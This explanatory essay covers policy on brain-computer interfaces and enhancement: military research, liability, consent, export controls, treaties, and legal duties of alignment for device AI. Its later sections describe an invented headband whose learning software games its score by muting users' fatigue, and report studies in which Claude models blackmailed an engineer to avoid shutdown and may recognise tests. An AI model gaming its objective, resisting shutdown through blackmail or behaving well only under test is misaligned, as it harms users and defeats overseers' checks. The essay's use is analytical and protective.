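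Unlike China's approval, which has already happened, its industrial plan consists of targets. *Guideline draws road map for BCI tech* (Wang, 2025) reports that seven government departments want technical breakthroughs by 2027 and faster adoption in manufacturing, health care and consumer products. They also want two or three globally influential companies by 2030. Shanghai's BCI business park, Neuro Space, aims for ten leading companies and five to ten products by the same year, according to China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* (2026). Companies had taken 60% of its office space about a year after it opened. This suggests commercial interest, but we can infer little about their devices from it. The consumer target matters most for enhancement because most consumers are healthy, though a headset could sell well without making anyone more capable.

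The United States and China also watch each other's military research. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing "purported brain-control weaponry". It published no evidence that such a weapon worked, and China rejected the accusation. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote in *Minds at War* (2020) that Chinese military researchers were following US brain research closely. Kosal and Putney predicted in *Neurotechnology and international security* that China would probably adopt BCIs earlier than the United States, although China started its national brain project later and with less money.

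### What has military research achieved?

The US military's research agency, DARPA, began a programme in 2018 to develop brain interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery. It wanted devices that could read from and write to several places in the brain within 50 milliseconds, for tasks such as controlling swarms of drones. In 2019 it funded six teams.

In 2022 a team led from Rice University used a magnetic field to activate chosen neurons in fruit flies in less than a second, which made the flies spread their wings. The researchers had first altered the flies' genes to make those neurons sensitive to heat, and injected the flies' brains with particles that warm up in a magnetic field. A soldier would need similar preparation, so the method is far from a helmet that anyone can put on.

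DARPA's implant research has gone further in people. In 2015 a paralysed woman used an implant to fly a simulated fighter jet, and in 2018 a DARPA official said that a person with an implant had controlled three simulated aircraft at once. Neither demonstration showed that a healthy pilot would do better with an implant than with ordinary controls.

The result closest to cognitive enhancement came from a DARPA-funded study of 25 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In the study, published in 2018, Ezzyat and colleagues used software to predict when a patient was about to fail to memorise a word. Stimulating the brain at those moments raised later recall by about 15%. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so healthy people might gain less or nothing.

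Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), researchers at the UN's disarmament research institute, concluded in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* that military uses were still at a very early stage and mostly confined to laboratories in a few countries. They considered controlling uncrewed vehicles one of the most probable uses, and commanders controlling soldiers' behaviour through implants one of the most speculative. But editors at the International Committee of the Red Cross, introducing Gielas's (2025) *Warfare at the speed of thought*, wrote that the United States and China were already field-testing BCIs. The article describes no such test, but armies may keep their best results secret.

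Gielas suggested that BCIs could save soldiers milliseconds, or even seconds. People typically take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and a BCI that skipped the hand movement could save only part of that. Saving whole seconds would require software that recognises a threat before the soldier does, and that software could show its warning on an ordinary screen instead of through a BCI.

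Armies that want speed can also use autonomous weapons instead of enhancing soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) described an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier in which ten drones used AI to identify their own targets and killed at least two soldiers. If such weapons keep improving, military competition may produce more autonomous drones and few enhanced soldiers.

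### Who is responsible for a shot fired by thought?

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States never joined that agreement but reviews weapons under its own rules.

A BCI that fires a gun clearly needs such a review, but an implant that improves a soldier's memory may not. Legal scholars quoted in the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* argue that a soldier whose implanted electrodes control a weapon becomes part of the weapon system. Their view would bring the implant under review, but Gielas worries that treating soldiers as components could weaken their legal protections as people.

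Software updates also complicate the legal review of weapons. According to a post on Articles of War, a blog published at the US military academy West Point, army lawyers base their review on a description supplied by the office that wants the weapon. A BCI's decoder often needs recalibration, so the description may be wrong within months. Lawyers could instead approve a maximum error rate and require a new review whenever tests show a higher one.

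In *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* (2026), Boothby, a retired British air commodore, examines how existing law applies to thought-controlled weapons and other brain technologies. An Articles of War series on the book includes posts on liability for thought-controlled weapons, hacking soldiers' BCIs and using brain tests on detainees.

Liability is hard to assign because war crimes generally require intent, and a decoder can misread what its user intends. Suppose a decoder checks every second whether a soldier intends to fire, and the soldier does in one second out of 1,000. The decoder detects 99% of real intentions, but also reports an intention in 1% of the other seconds. Over 1,000 seconds, it would issue about one correct command to fire and ten false ones, so only about 9% of its commands would match the soldier's intention.

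The decoder could wait for two detections in a row before issuing a command. If the soldier's intention lasted long enough and the errors were independent, about 91% of the commands would then be correct. But a fright that causes one false detection may cause another a second later. Requiring the soldier to press a button as well would be safer but would lose much of the speed that made the interface attractive.

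If a false command killed a civilian, the soldier might not be guilty because they never meant to fire. A commander is usually responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but here there may have been no crime. *Neurotechnology & the law* (Lloyd and Lambert, 2026) lists command responsibility among the principles that military neurotechnology challenges. The soldier's government would still be responsible under international law for what its armed forces did, so victims could have a claim even if no individual went to prison.

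Gielas suggested that BCIs could also help investigators by recording a soldier's stress and fatigue before a disputed shot. Investigators would need the original brain signals, because a log of the decoder's output would repeat any decoding errors.

Courts and commanders may hold enhanced soldiers responsible for their actions, as the US Air Force did in 2004. Two years earlier, an American pilot in Afghanistan had bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise, killing four. His lawyers argued that amphetamines, which the Air Force gave pilots to keep them awake, might have affected his judgement. The Air Force disagreed, and a general found him guilty of dereliction of duty.

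### Can a soldier refuse an implant?

The same pills show how limited a soldier's choice can be. Pilots signed a form stating that they took the amphetamines voluntarily but that a commander could ground any pilot who declined. A pilot who refused an implant might likewise keep their rank but lose their flying job.

US law protects soldiers more while a treatment is experimental. The Defense Department may not spend money on research with human subjects without their informed consent. It also needs soldiers' consent to give them an unapproved drug, unless the president waives this requirement. That rule does not mention devices. In 2003 a federal judge halted compulsory anthrax vaccination because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. After the FDA approved that use, the Pentagon made vaccination compulsory again for many troops.

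Approval can therefore weaken a soldier's right to refuse. The US military discharged more than 8,000 people for refusing COVID-19 vaccination before Congress ended the requirement. Brain surgery is far more intrusive than an injection, and a court might treat an order to have it differently. But soldiers, unlike most civilians whose employers demand a headset, cannot simply resign.

In 2020 France's defence ethics committee accepted research on augmenting soldiers, including with implants, because other countries might pursue it. But it opposed changes that would weaken a soldier's control over the use of force, interfere with free will or prevent a return to civilian life. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, said France would accept Iron Man's armour but not Spider-Man's genetic mutation. The committee's opinion is advisory, so a later minister could abandon it more easily than a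 statute.

A rule against interfering with free will would be hard to apply to closed-loop devices. Kamieński warned in *The promises and concerns of military neuroenhancement* that linking soldiers' brains to AI could weaken their ability to decide for themselves. Stimulation that calms a frightened soldier might help them think clearly, remove the fear that would have made them question an order, or do both.

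Brain data also gives commanders more power over their troops. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reported scientists' concerns that AI may be able to monitor soldiers' mental states before armies can protect the data from misuse. A soldier might agree to fatigue monitoring for safety and later find that the recordings had influenced a promotion decision.

### Going abroad for looser rules

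Civilians who want enhancement may have more options than soldiers because they can leave the country. Regulatory arbitrage means moving research, sales or treatment to the place with the loosest rules.

Companies already consider legal requirements when choosing where to run medical trials. NSCEB staff wrote that US bureaucracy pushes developers abroad and Australia and China attract them with faster recruitment and routes for trials initiated by researchers. In Australia, many trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the national regulator. Synchron tested its stent electrodes in four patients in Melbourne before its US trial, but the technology came from the University of Melbourne, so the company had other reasons to start there.

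These were trials in patients, and moving a trial abroad does not let a company skip approval at home. It can still speed up that approval, because the FDA accepts foreign data that meets its standards. The NSCEB staff proposed making US trials faster, partly by having a single ethics committee review a trial held at several hospitals. This would remove some duplication without lowering the standard of evidence. If a government also relaxed its safety requirements to win trials back, foreign competition would have weakened its rules.

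Some places offer treatments that have not passed the usual trials. Próspera, a privately run economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses choose which set of regulations to follow. The US entrepreneur Bryan Johnson travelled there in 2023 for an experimental gene therapy that he hoped would slow ageing. He was not ill, so the treatment counts as enhancement in the sense used here. Honduras's Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera continued to operate. A company that put brain implants in healthy clients there would risk losing its legal basis while those clients still needed care.

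Montana has tried something similar within the United States. A 2023 law lets people who are not terminally ill seek experimental drugs and devices that have completed only the first phase of trials, and a 2025 law created licences for clinics that provide experimental treatments. But federal law generally forbids companies from shipping unapproved high-risk devices to other states outside an authorised trial, and the federal "right to try" law covers drugs but not devices. A Montana clinic would therefore struggle to obtain a brain implant unless the manufacturer was willing to defy the FDA.

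A ban at home makes treatment more expensive even if people can travel abroad for it. In the earlier bonus-pool example, the first worker to adopt a device gains 5.8. If travel and private follow-up added 3 to the cost, that worker would still gain 2.8 by going. If they added 6, nobody would go. The extra cost could be high for an implant, which needs wound checks, software updates and perhaps further surgery. It would probably be lower for a headset, which can arrive by post, or an AI assistant, which needs only an internet connection.

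Arbitrage would therefore let some wealthy people get implants without making implants common. The ban would partly succeed, but the advantages could become concentrated among people who were already ahead. Doctors at home would have to treat any complications, since denying emergency care to enforce a ban would be cruel.

### Export controls and technical standards

A government can try to slow its rivals by restricting what they may buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), which administers export controls, listed BCIs for possible controls in 2018 and asked for public comments in October 2021. Companies and universities replied that badly designed controls could harm US competitiveness and slow research. Some thought narrow controls might work if several countries adopted them together, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer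 Tech, BIS Hears* (2022).

In June 2026 the bureau sent the White House a rule on "critical technologies" for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The rule relies on the same law the bureau had cited when it considered controls on BCIs, but the announcement did not mention BCIs.

Export controls on BCIs would probably have a limited effect on China, which already has domestic manufacturers and an approved implant. Many of the components and decoding methods also have ordinary medical uses, and Mantellassi and Madziwa, who supported exploring controls, advised governments to avoid obstructing medical innovation. Export controls do not restrict enhancement in the country that imposes them. They may make enhancement there more likely if officials want to stay ahead of a rival that is developing its own devices.

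Technical standards are easier for rivals to agree on. ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on BCIs that has published a shared vocabulary. China provides the committee's secretariat. China wants a system of BCI standards by 2027, according to Xinhua's *China aims to achieve breakthroughs in brain-computer interface technology by 2027* (2025). A further international standard could specify how companies measure accuracy, delay and adverse events, so that a regulator in one country could interpret a trial from another.

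Standards can shape enhancement by making unsafe products easier to identify. They are unlikely to prevent it, because a company that meets an international standard can usually sell in more countries.

### What could a treaty ban?

Gielas reports that scholars consider a worldwide ban on military BCIs disproportionate, because it could delay treatments for patients. A treaty could instead ban implants in soldiers, or stop armies from using BCIs to control weapons directly.

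One precedent is a 1995 agreement that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. A Chinese company had already offered such a laser for sale, and the US Army had been preparing to produce another. Governments gave up these weapons but kept lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. They lost little by agreeing, since soldiers had many other ways to disable an enemy.

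Autonomous weapons are a less encouraging precedent. UN experts discussed them for about a decade, and their final report did little more than restate existing law, according to Articles of War. Such weapons had already killed people before governments were due to decide, in Geneva in November 2026, whether to negotiate a treaty. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider new international instruments for neurotechnology premature. UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology is not binding, and it has no military equivalent.

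Nobody yet knows which military BCIs will work, so negotiators who act now might ban something harmless and miss something dangerous. But if they wait, governments may find it harder to give up a device once their soldiers depend on it. A temporary agreement not to put implants in healthy soldiers would avoid some of this difficulty, because armies would give up almost nothing today and could review the agreement as the evidence improved.

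### How could inspectors tell who was cheating?

An implant shows up on a scan, but its software does not. The table compares what inspectors could check under different rules.

| Rule | What inspectors could check | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No implants in healthy soldiers | Scans of randomly chosen soldiers | Hide implanted soldiers or call the implants medical |
| No implants that stimulate healthy soldiers' brains | Whether a device has stimulation circuits | Use devices from a secret factory |
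| No direct control of weapons | Weapon tests and software records | Add the function after the inspection |
| No enhancement headsets | Very little | Put the headsets away |

Scans could work well in principle. If 1% of a force of 10,000 had implants, scanning 300 soldiers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the government would have to give inspectors an honest list of its soldiers, including special forces whose identities it normally keeps secret. The soldiers would also have to let foreign inspectors scan their brains or skulls.

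Finding an implant in a soldier would not prove cheating, because it might be there to treat epilepsy. Inspectors could ask for medical records, but a government could falsify them. Inspectors could also compare the implant's software with a registered version, using a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A match would show only that the software was the same on the day of the inspection, and would not reveal everything a complex AI decoder could do.

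Imperfect inspections can sustain an agreement if they expose cheating soon enough. Suppose two governments each gain 4 points a year when neither enhances its soldiers, compared with a race in which both do. A government that cheats while the other abstains gains 10 points a year until the other finds out and the race begins, which reduces both governments' gains to zero. Over ten years, keeping the agreement brings each government 40 points. Cheating brings 10 points if inspectors discover it after one year and 50 if they take five, so a government gains more by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than four years.

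Inspectors might find a large implant programme within four years, because surgeons, manufacturers and soldiers would all know about it. They would be much less likely to find a new function added to headsets that an army already used to monitor fatigue.

### Does competition make restraint futile?

Many strategists doubt that restraint can last. The British and German defence ministries argued in a 2021 paper on human augmentation that national interest, rather than ethical argument, would ultimately decide whether armies use it. Mantellassi and Madziwa warned of an "enhancement race" in which governments abandon safeguards for fear of falling behind.

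There is some historical support for the view that military competition undermines such rules. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. An agreement that holds in peacetime may also collapse when a government expects to fight soon. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia.

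But governments have also limited weapons that work. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the members had destroyed all of these stockpiles. The treaty has not prevented every attack, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but it has made these weapons much rarer than they would be if every army kept a stockpile.

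Military BCIs should be easier to limit than landmines were, at least for now, because no army relies on them. That could change quickly if one side showed that an implant gave its soldiers a clear advantage. Even false reports of such an advantage could start an arms race, so governments have a reason to publish more about what their programmes have achieved.

A military race would not automatically end restrictions on civilians. The US Air Force gave pilots amphetamines while civilians could go to prison for possessing them without a prescription. A government could allow implants for a few soldiers and forbid them for office workers. But soldiers leave the army, and a veteran with a working implant would compete for civilian jobs. Removing the implant would require another operation, and veterans who kept theirs would have an enhancement that the law denied to other healthy civilians.

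## Could the law require an enhancement device's AI to be aligned?

A government that allows enhancement, perhaps because rival countries already do, can still set conditions on the AI inside each device. An alignment requirement would let a company sell a device only after showing that its AI acts in the user's interest without endangering other people. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want and need.

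Safety tests for brain stimulators mainly check for injuries such as burns and seizures. A device could pass them all and still harm its user by doing the wrong task very well.

### An invented example: the headband that hides fatigue

A company might sell a closed-loop headband to office workers who want to concentrate for longer. The headband reads EEG signals, stimulates the brain through the scalp, and measures the effect. Its software improves by reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries different actions and repeats those that earn a higher score. The company might use the number of hours worked each day as the score, because a laptop can easily count them.

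The software first finds that a short pulse when the user's attention drifts adds half an hour of work a day. It then finds that if it stimulates the brain just before the user would normally take a break, the user stops feeling tired and carries on, which adds three hours. Since the score counts only hours, the software settles on muting fatigue, although nobody at the company intended this.

| | Before | After three months |
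|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per day (the score) | 8 | 11 |
| Share of work wasted through mistakes | 5% | 35% |
| Useful hours of work | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Hours of sleep | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Tiredness the user reports, out of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Satisfaction the user reports, out of 10 | 7 | 9 |

The score has risen by 38%, while useful work has fallen by 6%. The user recommends the headband to friends despite sleeping badly and making poor decisions.

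No known device can mute fatigue this selectively, but two consumer headbands, FRENZ and Elemind, already monitor EEG during sleep and respond with sound in real time (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025). AI researchers call the software's behaviour specification gaming, in which an AI finds a way to score highly that its designers did not intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a brain interface scored on speed or engagement might learn to nudge its user's moods or choices, possibly without the user noticing.

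### Why consent and satisfaction ratings miss the harm

The headband's user agreed to stimulation that helps with concentration. The consent form could not have mentioned that the device would mute fatigue, because the software learned to do this after the sale. The company could ask for consent again every month, but the user would sincerely agree each time, because people usually stop working too hard when they feel exhausted, and this user no longer feels it.

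People judge their own tiredness poorly even without a device. In a 2003 experiment, Van Dongen and colleagues limited some healthy adults to six hours or less in bed each night for two weeks. They came to perform as poorly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, yet they reported feeling only slightly sleepy.

If the company added satisfaction ratings to the score to protect its customers, it could make the problem worse. Muting fatigue raised satisfaction from 7 to 9, so the software would be rewarded even more for doing it. Asking users to take a week off might also mislead them, because their tiredness would return and they might conclude that they need the headband.

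Because the headband can change how the user feels, checks are more reliable when they measure something other than feelings, such as hours of sleep, mistakes at work or reaction times. A partner or colleague might also notice a change that the user has missed.

Muting fatigue is not always against a person's interest. A surgeon in the tenth hour of an operation might choose it, knowing the trade-off. The headband is misaligned because its user does not know about the trade-off and would reject it if they did. A blanket ban on muting fatigue would protect the office worker but also stop the surgeon from making that choice.

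### A duty of loyalty for brain devices

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work in computer science, law and policy, propose that AI in brain-computer interfaces should have fiduciary duties. These are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for another person, as a doctor or trustee must. Patients depend on doctors partly because they cannot check a diagnosis themselves. Users of these devices are in an even weaker position, because they cannot see how the AI interprets their brain signals and it may act within milliseconds.

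The proposal has three duties:

- **Loyalty:** the AI must not put profit or a third party's interests above the user's welfare, and the user must learn of anything that might compromise its loyalty.
- **Care:** the developer must test and monitor the system thoroughly, and the system must support the user's own decisions.
- **Confidentiality:** the system must expose as little revealing brain data as possible, and share it only with informed consent.

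Since the headband company did not deliberately betray its customers, its main failure was carelessness in never checking what its software had learned to do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest building these duties into a device with a "guardian model", a separate AI that checks each action the main AI proposes and can block it. Developers would give the guardian written rules. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists would then rate its decisions in simulated cases, and training would reward the decisions they approved. The guardian could also learn from examples of how human professionals handle sensitive information.

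Testers would also try to trick the guardian, and mathematical proofs could show that certain rules hold, such as a ban on sending out raw brain recordings. Engineers would isolate the device's chips from one another, because a compromised chip from one supplier could leak data or distort the results.

In one of the proposal's examples, a paralysed person controls a robotic arm. The AI might detect brain activity that precedes a conscious decision to reach for a cup. If designers cared only about speed, the arm might start moving before the person had decided. Under the fiduciary design, the early signal could make the arm more responsive, but only a conscious intention could move it. This assumes that software can tell the two signals apart, which will be difficult with a noisy recording.

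A guardian that checked each action separately would miss the headband's fault, because one pulse does little harm and the damage comes from thousands of them over three months. To protect the user's health, the guardian would need a running total of stimulation and information about the user's sleep, so it would have to collect more personal data.

The guardian would also make mistakes. If the headband proposes 1,000 pulses a day and 10 are against the user's interest, a guardian that catches 95% of the bad ones will let one through every two days on average. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones, the user will lose about 20 useful pulses a day. A stricter guardian would catch more bad pulses but also block more good ones.

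Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise that an overcautious AI could become useless or paternalistic. They suggest that the AI warn users about risks instead of simply refusing, and pause to explain if someone seems confused or under pressure. This respects the user's choice, but offers less protection to someone whose judgement the device has already impaired.

### Who would enforce the duty?

The proposal combines software with institutional oversight. Independent boards with expertise in neuroscience and AI would evaluate devices regularly, and regulators would have access to continuous monitoring. Companies could set up committees to review products before release, or place brain data in a trust that owes its duties to users.

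Bhattacharjee and colleagues also drafted a clause for privacy laws. It would make any business that collects or processes neural data a "Fiduciary Data Controller" with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. The business would have to make substantial AI decisions explainable, so that regulators, auditors and consumers could check whether the system had acted in the consumer's interest.

The clause sensibly places the legal duty on the company rather than the software, because a company can pay compensation. But like the state privacy laws, it applies only where neural data is collected, so it would not cover stimulators that never record or AI assistants with no sensor.

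The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection in 2019 to Jack Balkin's similar proposal for online platforms. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when users stay online for longer. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a new duty to users would come first. That answers the legal objection, but a device company would still have a financial reason to interpret users' "best interests" in its own favour. If employers were its main customers, it would be tempted to treat longer working hours as good for everyone.

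### Treating the person and the AI as a pair

Gutoreva and colleagues look for alignment in the combined behaviour of the person and the AI. Under their proposal, "cognitive co-regulation", people keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and explores possibilities. They say the AI should disclose its sources where possible, state its uncertainty, and prompt people to check its work when much is at stake.

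Testing the AI and its user together could reveal harms that testing the AI alone would miss. For example, a homework assistant that answers every question correctly appears well aligned, but the pupil using it may be losing the ability to do maths.

Alignment is difficult to measure. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using mutual information, which measures how much one series of decisions reveals about another. If the headband and its user each choose "continue" half the time and "stop" half the time, and they agree 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Perfect agreement would give 1 bit. But the figure would be the same whichever of them was following the other.

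Researchers could switch off the stimulation on randomly chosen days to find out whether the headband influences when the user stops work. If the user stopped three hours earlier on those days, the headband must have been influencing the decision. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that measuring their main concepts remains an open problem, so a regulator could not yet apply their framework.

Co-regulation also requires that the user and the headband can each correct the other. Fatigue is how the user corrects the headband, so once it is gone, only the headband can correct the user. A safer design would include a warning that the headband cannot influence, such as an alert from another company's sleep tracker.

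### Whose interests should the AI serve?

An AI may be aligned with its maker but not its user. A headband that made people anxious when their subscription was about to end would increase the maker's revenue at their expense. If an employer bought the headband, the AI might serve the employer by prolonging the working day or reporting which workers seemed bored.

An AI that is aligned with its user, in the sense of doing what the user wants, can still harm the public. A lorry driver might want the headband to keep them awake for 20 hours, which would endanger other road users. A fraudster might use it to concentrate on deceiving pensioners.

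Fiduciary law already deals with similar conflicts. A lawyer must be loyal to a client but may not help the client plan a crime. Likewise, a headband could stop suppressing a driver's sleepiness once the driver reached the legal limit on working hours. The driver would lose one function, and the company would not need to know what the driver was thinking.

Having the AI look for criminal intentions and report them would be far more intrusive. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists may have to protect people whom a patient threatens, but the patient in that case had chosen to speak. Brain activity might reveal a passing thought that the person never meant to act on, or the AI might misinterpret the activity. An alignment requirement should therefore protect the public by limiting what a device does rather than by having it screen its user's thoughts for criminal intent.

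### The older debate about moral enhancement

In 2008, well before companies combined AI with brain devices, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that enhancing people's cognition without also improving their morality could be disastrous. They reasoned that it is usually easier to cause harm than to do an equal amount of good, and that scientific progress lets ever smaller groups kill large numbers of people. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress and increase the number of people able to misuse it.

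An example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. Suppose 10,000 people know how to make a deadly virus, and one person in 100,000 would want to release it. The expected number of people with both the skill and the desire would then be 0.1. If enhancement gave a million people the skill, the expected number would rise to 10. Moral enhancement would have to make 99% of the dangerous people harmless to restore the original risk.

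Persson and Savulescu suggested that if safe moral enhancement ever became possible, it should perhaps be compulsory, because those who need it most would be least likely to volunteer. But nobody has found a reliable way to make people more moral. Oxytocin, a hormone that once seemed promising, may increase favouritism towards a person's own group.

John Harris replied in 2011 that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. Refraining from cruelty would no longer be a moral achievement if a drug or device made cruelty impossible. He also argued that many moral failures depend on false beliefs, such as racist beliefs about other people's abilities, and that better reasoning can correct those beliefs. On this view, cognitive enhancement can itself make people more moral. This second argument is weaker when applied to a clever person who understands the harm they would cause and wants to cause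 it anyway.

Savulescu and Persson answered with a 2012 thought experiment about a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's brain and intervenes only when someone is about to form an intention to do grave harm. It then changes the person's mind without their noticing. They argued that preventing murder and other terrible acts could justify this loss of freedom. Their machine is a closed-loop device aligned with the public's interests over its user's. Harris thinks it would destroy the freedom that makes moral choice valuable.

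An alignment requirement avoids much of Harris's objection because it restricts the AI without changing the user's character. The lorry driver whose headband stops working after the legal limit can still choose to drive on. But the requirement does not remove Persson and Savulescu's worry. An AI that improves memory and concentration as its user wants will help a would-be terrorist as much as a medical student, and none of the device's functions may look dangerous.

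### Can developers train an AI to be aligned?

The best evidence comes from language models. Anthropic has tested its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which the AI could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training older Claude models to behave better.

Their most direct method was to train a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's reasons, and to about 1% with more examples. However, training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A model could therefore do well on the test without becoming much safer elsewhere.

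The training generalized better when the researchers used conversations in which a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. This achieved a similar improvement with about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wanted Claude to have, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

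These results are encouraging, but Anthropic's later assessment was more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company therefore cannot assume that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, although Kutasov and colleagues showed that it can.

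Developers have done better with faults they can measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. The models improved on all ten without becoming less capable. The headband company could similarly train its software to protect sleep once it decided to measure sleep. This method is less likely to help with harms that nobody has thought to measure.

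### Can outsiders check the result?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it detected a test.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

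METR's access was limited too. Its reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. Auditors should not need the company's permission to publish a legally required audit.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but according to Cotra, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on them.

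Today's general-purpose models therefore could not satisfy a law that required proof of alignment in every situation. A narrower requirement might still be feasible for a headband that performs only one function.

### What applies to brain devices, and what doesn't

Regulators of brain devices should not publish every test in advance. A company could train its software to pass the published cases without making the device safer in other situations. Companies may also cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them.

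Regulators should also test an AI in the setting where people will use it. Kutasov and colleagues traced much of Claude's misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the test involved using software tools. Moving from text to brain stimulation is a much larger change, so an AI that gives sensible written advice about sleep might still control a stimulator badly.

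Some findings do not apply because the headband's software is different from a large language model. Its controller might be a small program that turns an EEG reading into one of ten levels of current. Such a program cannot read a document about good values, so engineers could not teach it the reasons behind them. But they could check every level it can produce and add a circuit that blocks the highest ones. The program is also far less likely than a large language model to detect that it is being tested.

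A small controller's effects on people are harder to check. Researchers can read what a chatbot wrote, but no transcript shows how a pulse changed someone's feelings. Lindsey described growing concern that language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and the controller produces no written reasoning. Researchers have to observe the device's users, and some effects take months to appear.

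If a company connects the headband to a general AI model that sets goals and interprets moods, verifying the device raises the same problems as verifying a language model. A sensible rule would require either more evidence for that design or limits that the model cannot change.

### What a workable rule could test

A regulator could replace the vague question "Is this AI aligned?" with five more specific requirements.

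| Requirement | What the maker would have to show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable objective | What the software's score rewards, and that users don't do worse as it rises | The software learns something the score does not reveal |
| Limits on stimulation | Caps on strength, daily total and hours of use | Harm occurs within the caps |
| Logs | When the device stimulated, what triggered it and which software version was running | The logs reveal private mental states |
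| An outside audit | Results from independent testers who choose their own cases | Rare or delayed harms do not appear |
| An off switch | That the user can stop stimulation safely at any time | A user who feels fine never presses it |

The headband would fail the requirement on its objective, because sleep and accuracy fell as the score rose. It might pass the other four, depending on where the regulator set the caps and what the auditors measured. An off switch is essential, but it protects people only if they know when to use it. The device could therefore switch itself off when sleep fell below an agreed level, tell the user why, and then let them restart it.

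Auditors could randomly assign people to a working headband or a sham one. If sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 20 minutes' sleep a night. It would still probably miss rare harms. If the headband caused severe depression in one user in 1,000, there would be an 87% chance that none of the 140 users in the trial developed it, so companies would have to keep monitoring customers after the sale.

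Software that keeps learning creates another difficulty, because after a month each customer has a slightly different product. The company could freeze the software and submit every major update for testing. Or it could let the software adapt within fixed limits, and auditors could test whether it stays safe across many users. Frozen software is easier to check, but a brain device usually needs some adjustment as its signals change.

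### What compliance would cost

The cost per device would depend heavily on sales. As an illustration, a trial with 280 people at $3,000 each would cost $840,000, and audits and secure storage for logs might bring the total to $1.5 million. That would add $150 to each headband if the company sold 10,000, but only $1.50 if it sold a million, so a strict rule could favour large companies. Regulators could reduce the burden on small companies by providing shared testing facilities and setting lighter requirements for devices that only record.

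Safer devices might also be less attractive. In the earlier bonus-pool example, a device doubles its user's output, and the first worker to adopt it ends up with 15.8. If a compliant device at the same price raised output by only 80%, that worker would end up with 13.9. Workers who did not know about the hidden harm would prefer the more powerful device. Sellers who followed a voluntary standard would therefore lose customers in the most competitive jobs. A law that applied to every seller would remove this disadvantage, except against devices bought abroad.

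### How close is existing law?

No law or recognised standard yet requires companies to show that an enhancement device's AI acts in its user's interest, though several include parts of such a requirement. The EU's AI Act probably comes closest. Its duties for high-risk systems include automatic logs and a way to interrupt the system. They would probably cover AI in a stimulation headset, because an outside body must already assess such products, but they will not apply to these devices until August 2028. The Commission's proposed revision of device law could change how they apply. The Act's ban on manipulation is already in force, but it covers only manipulation that involves significant harm.

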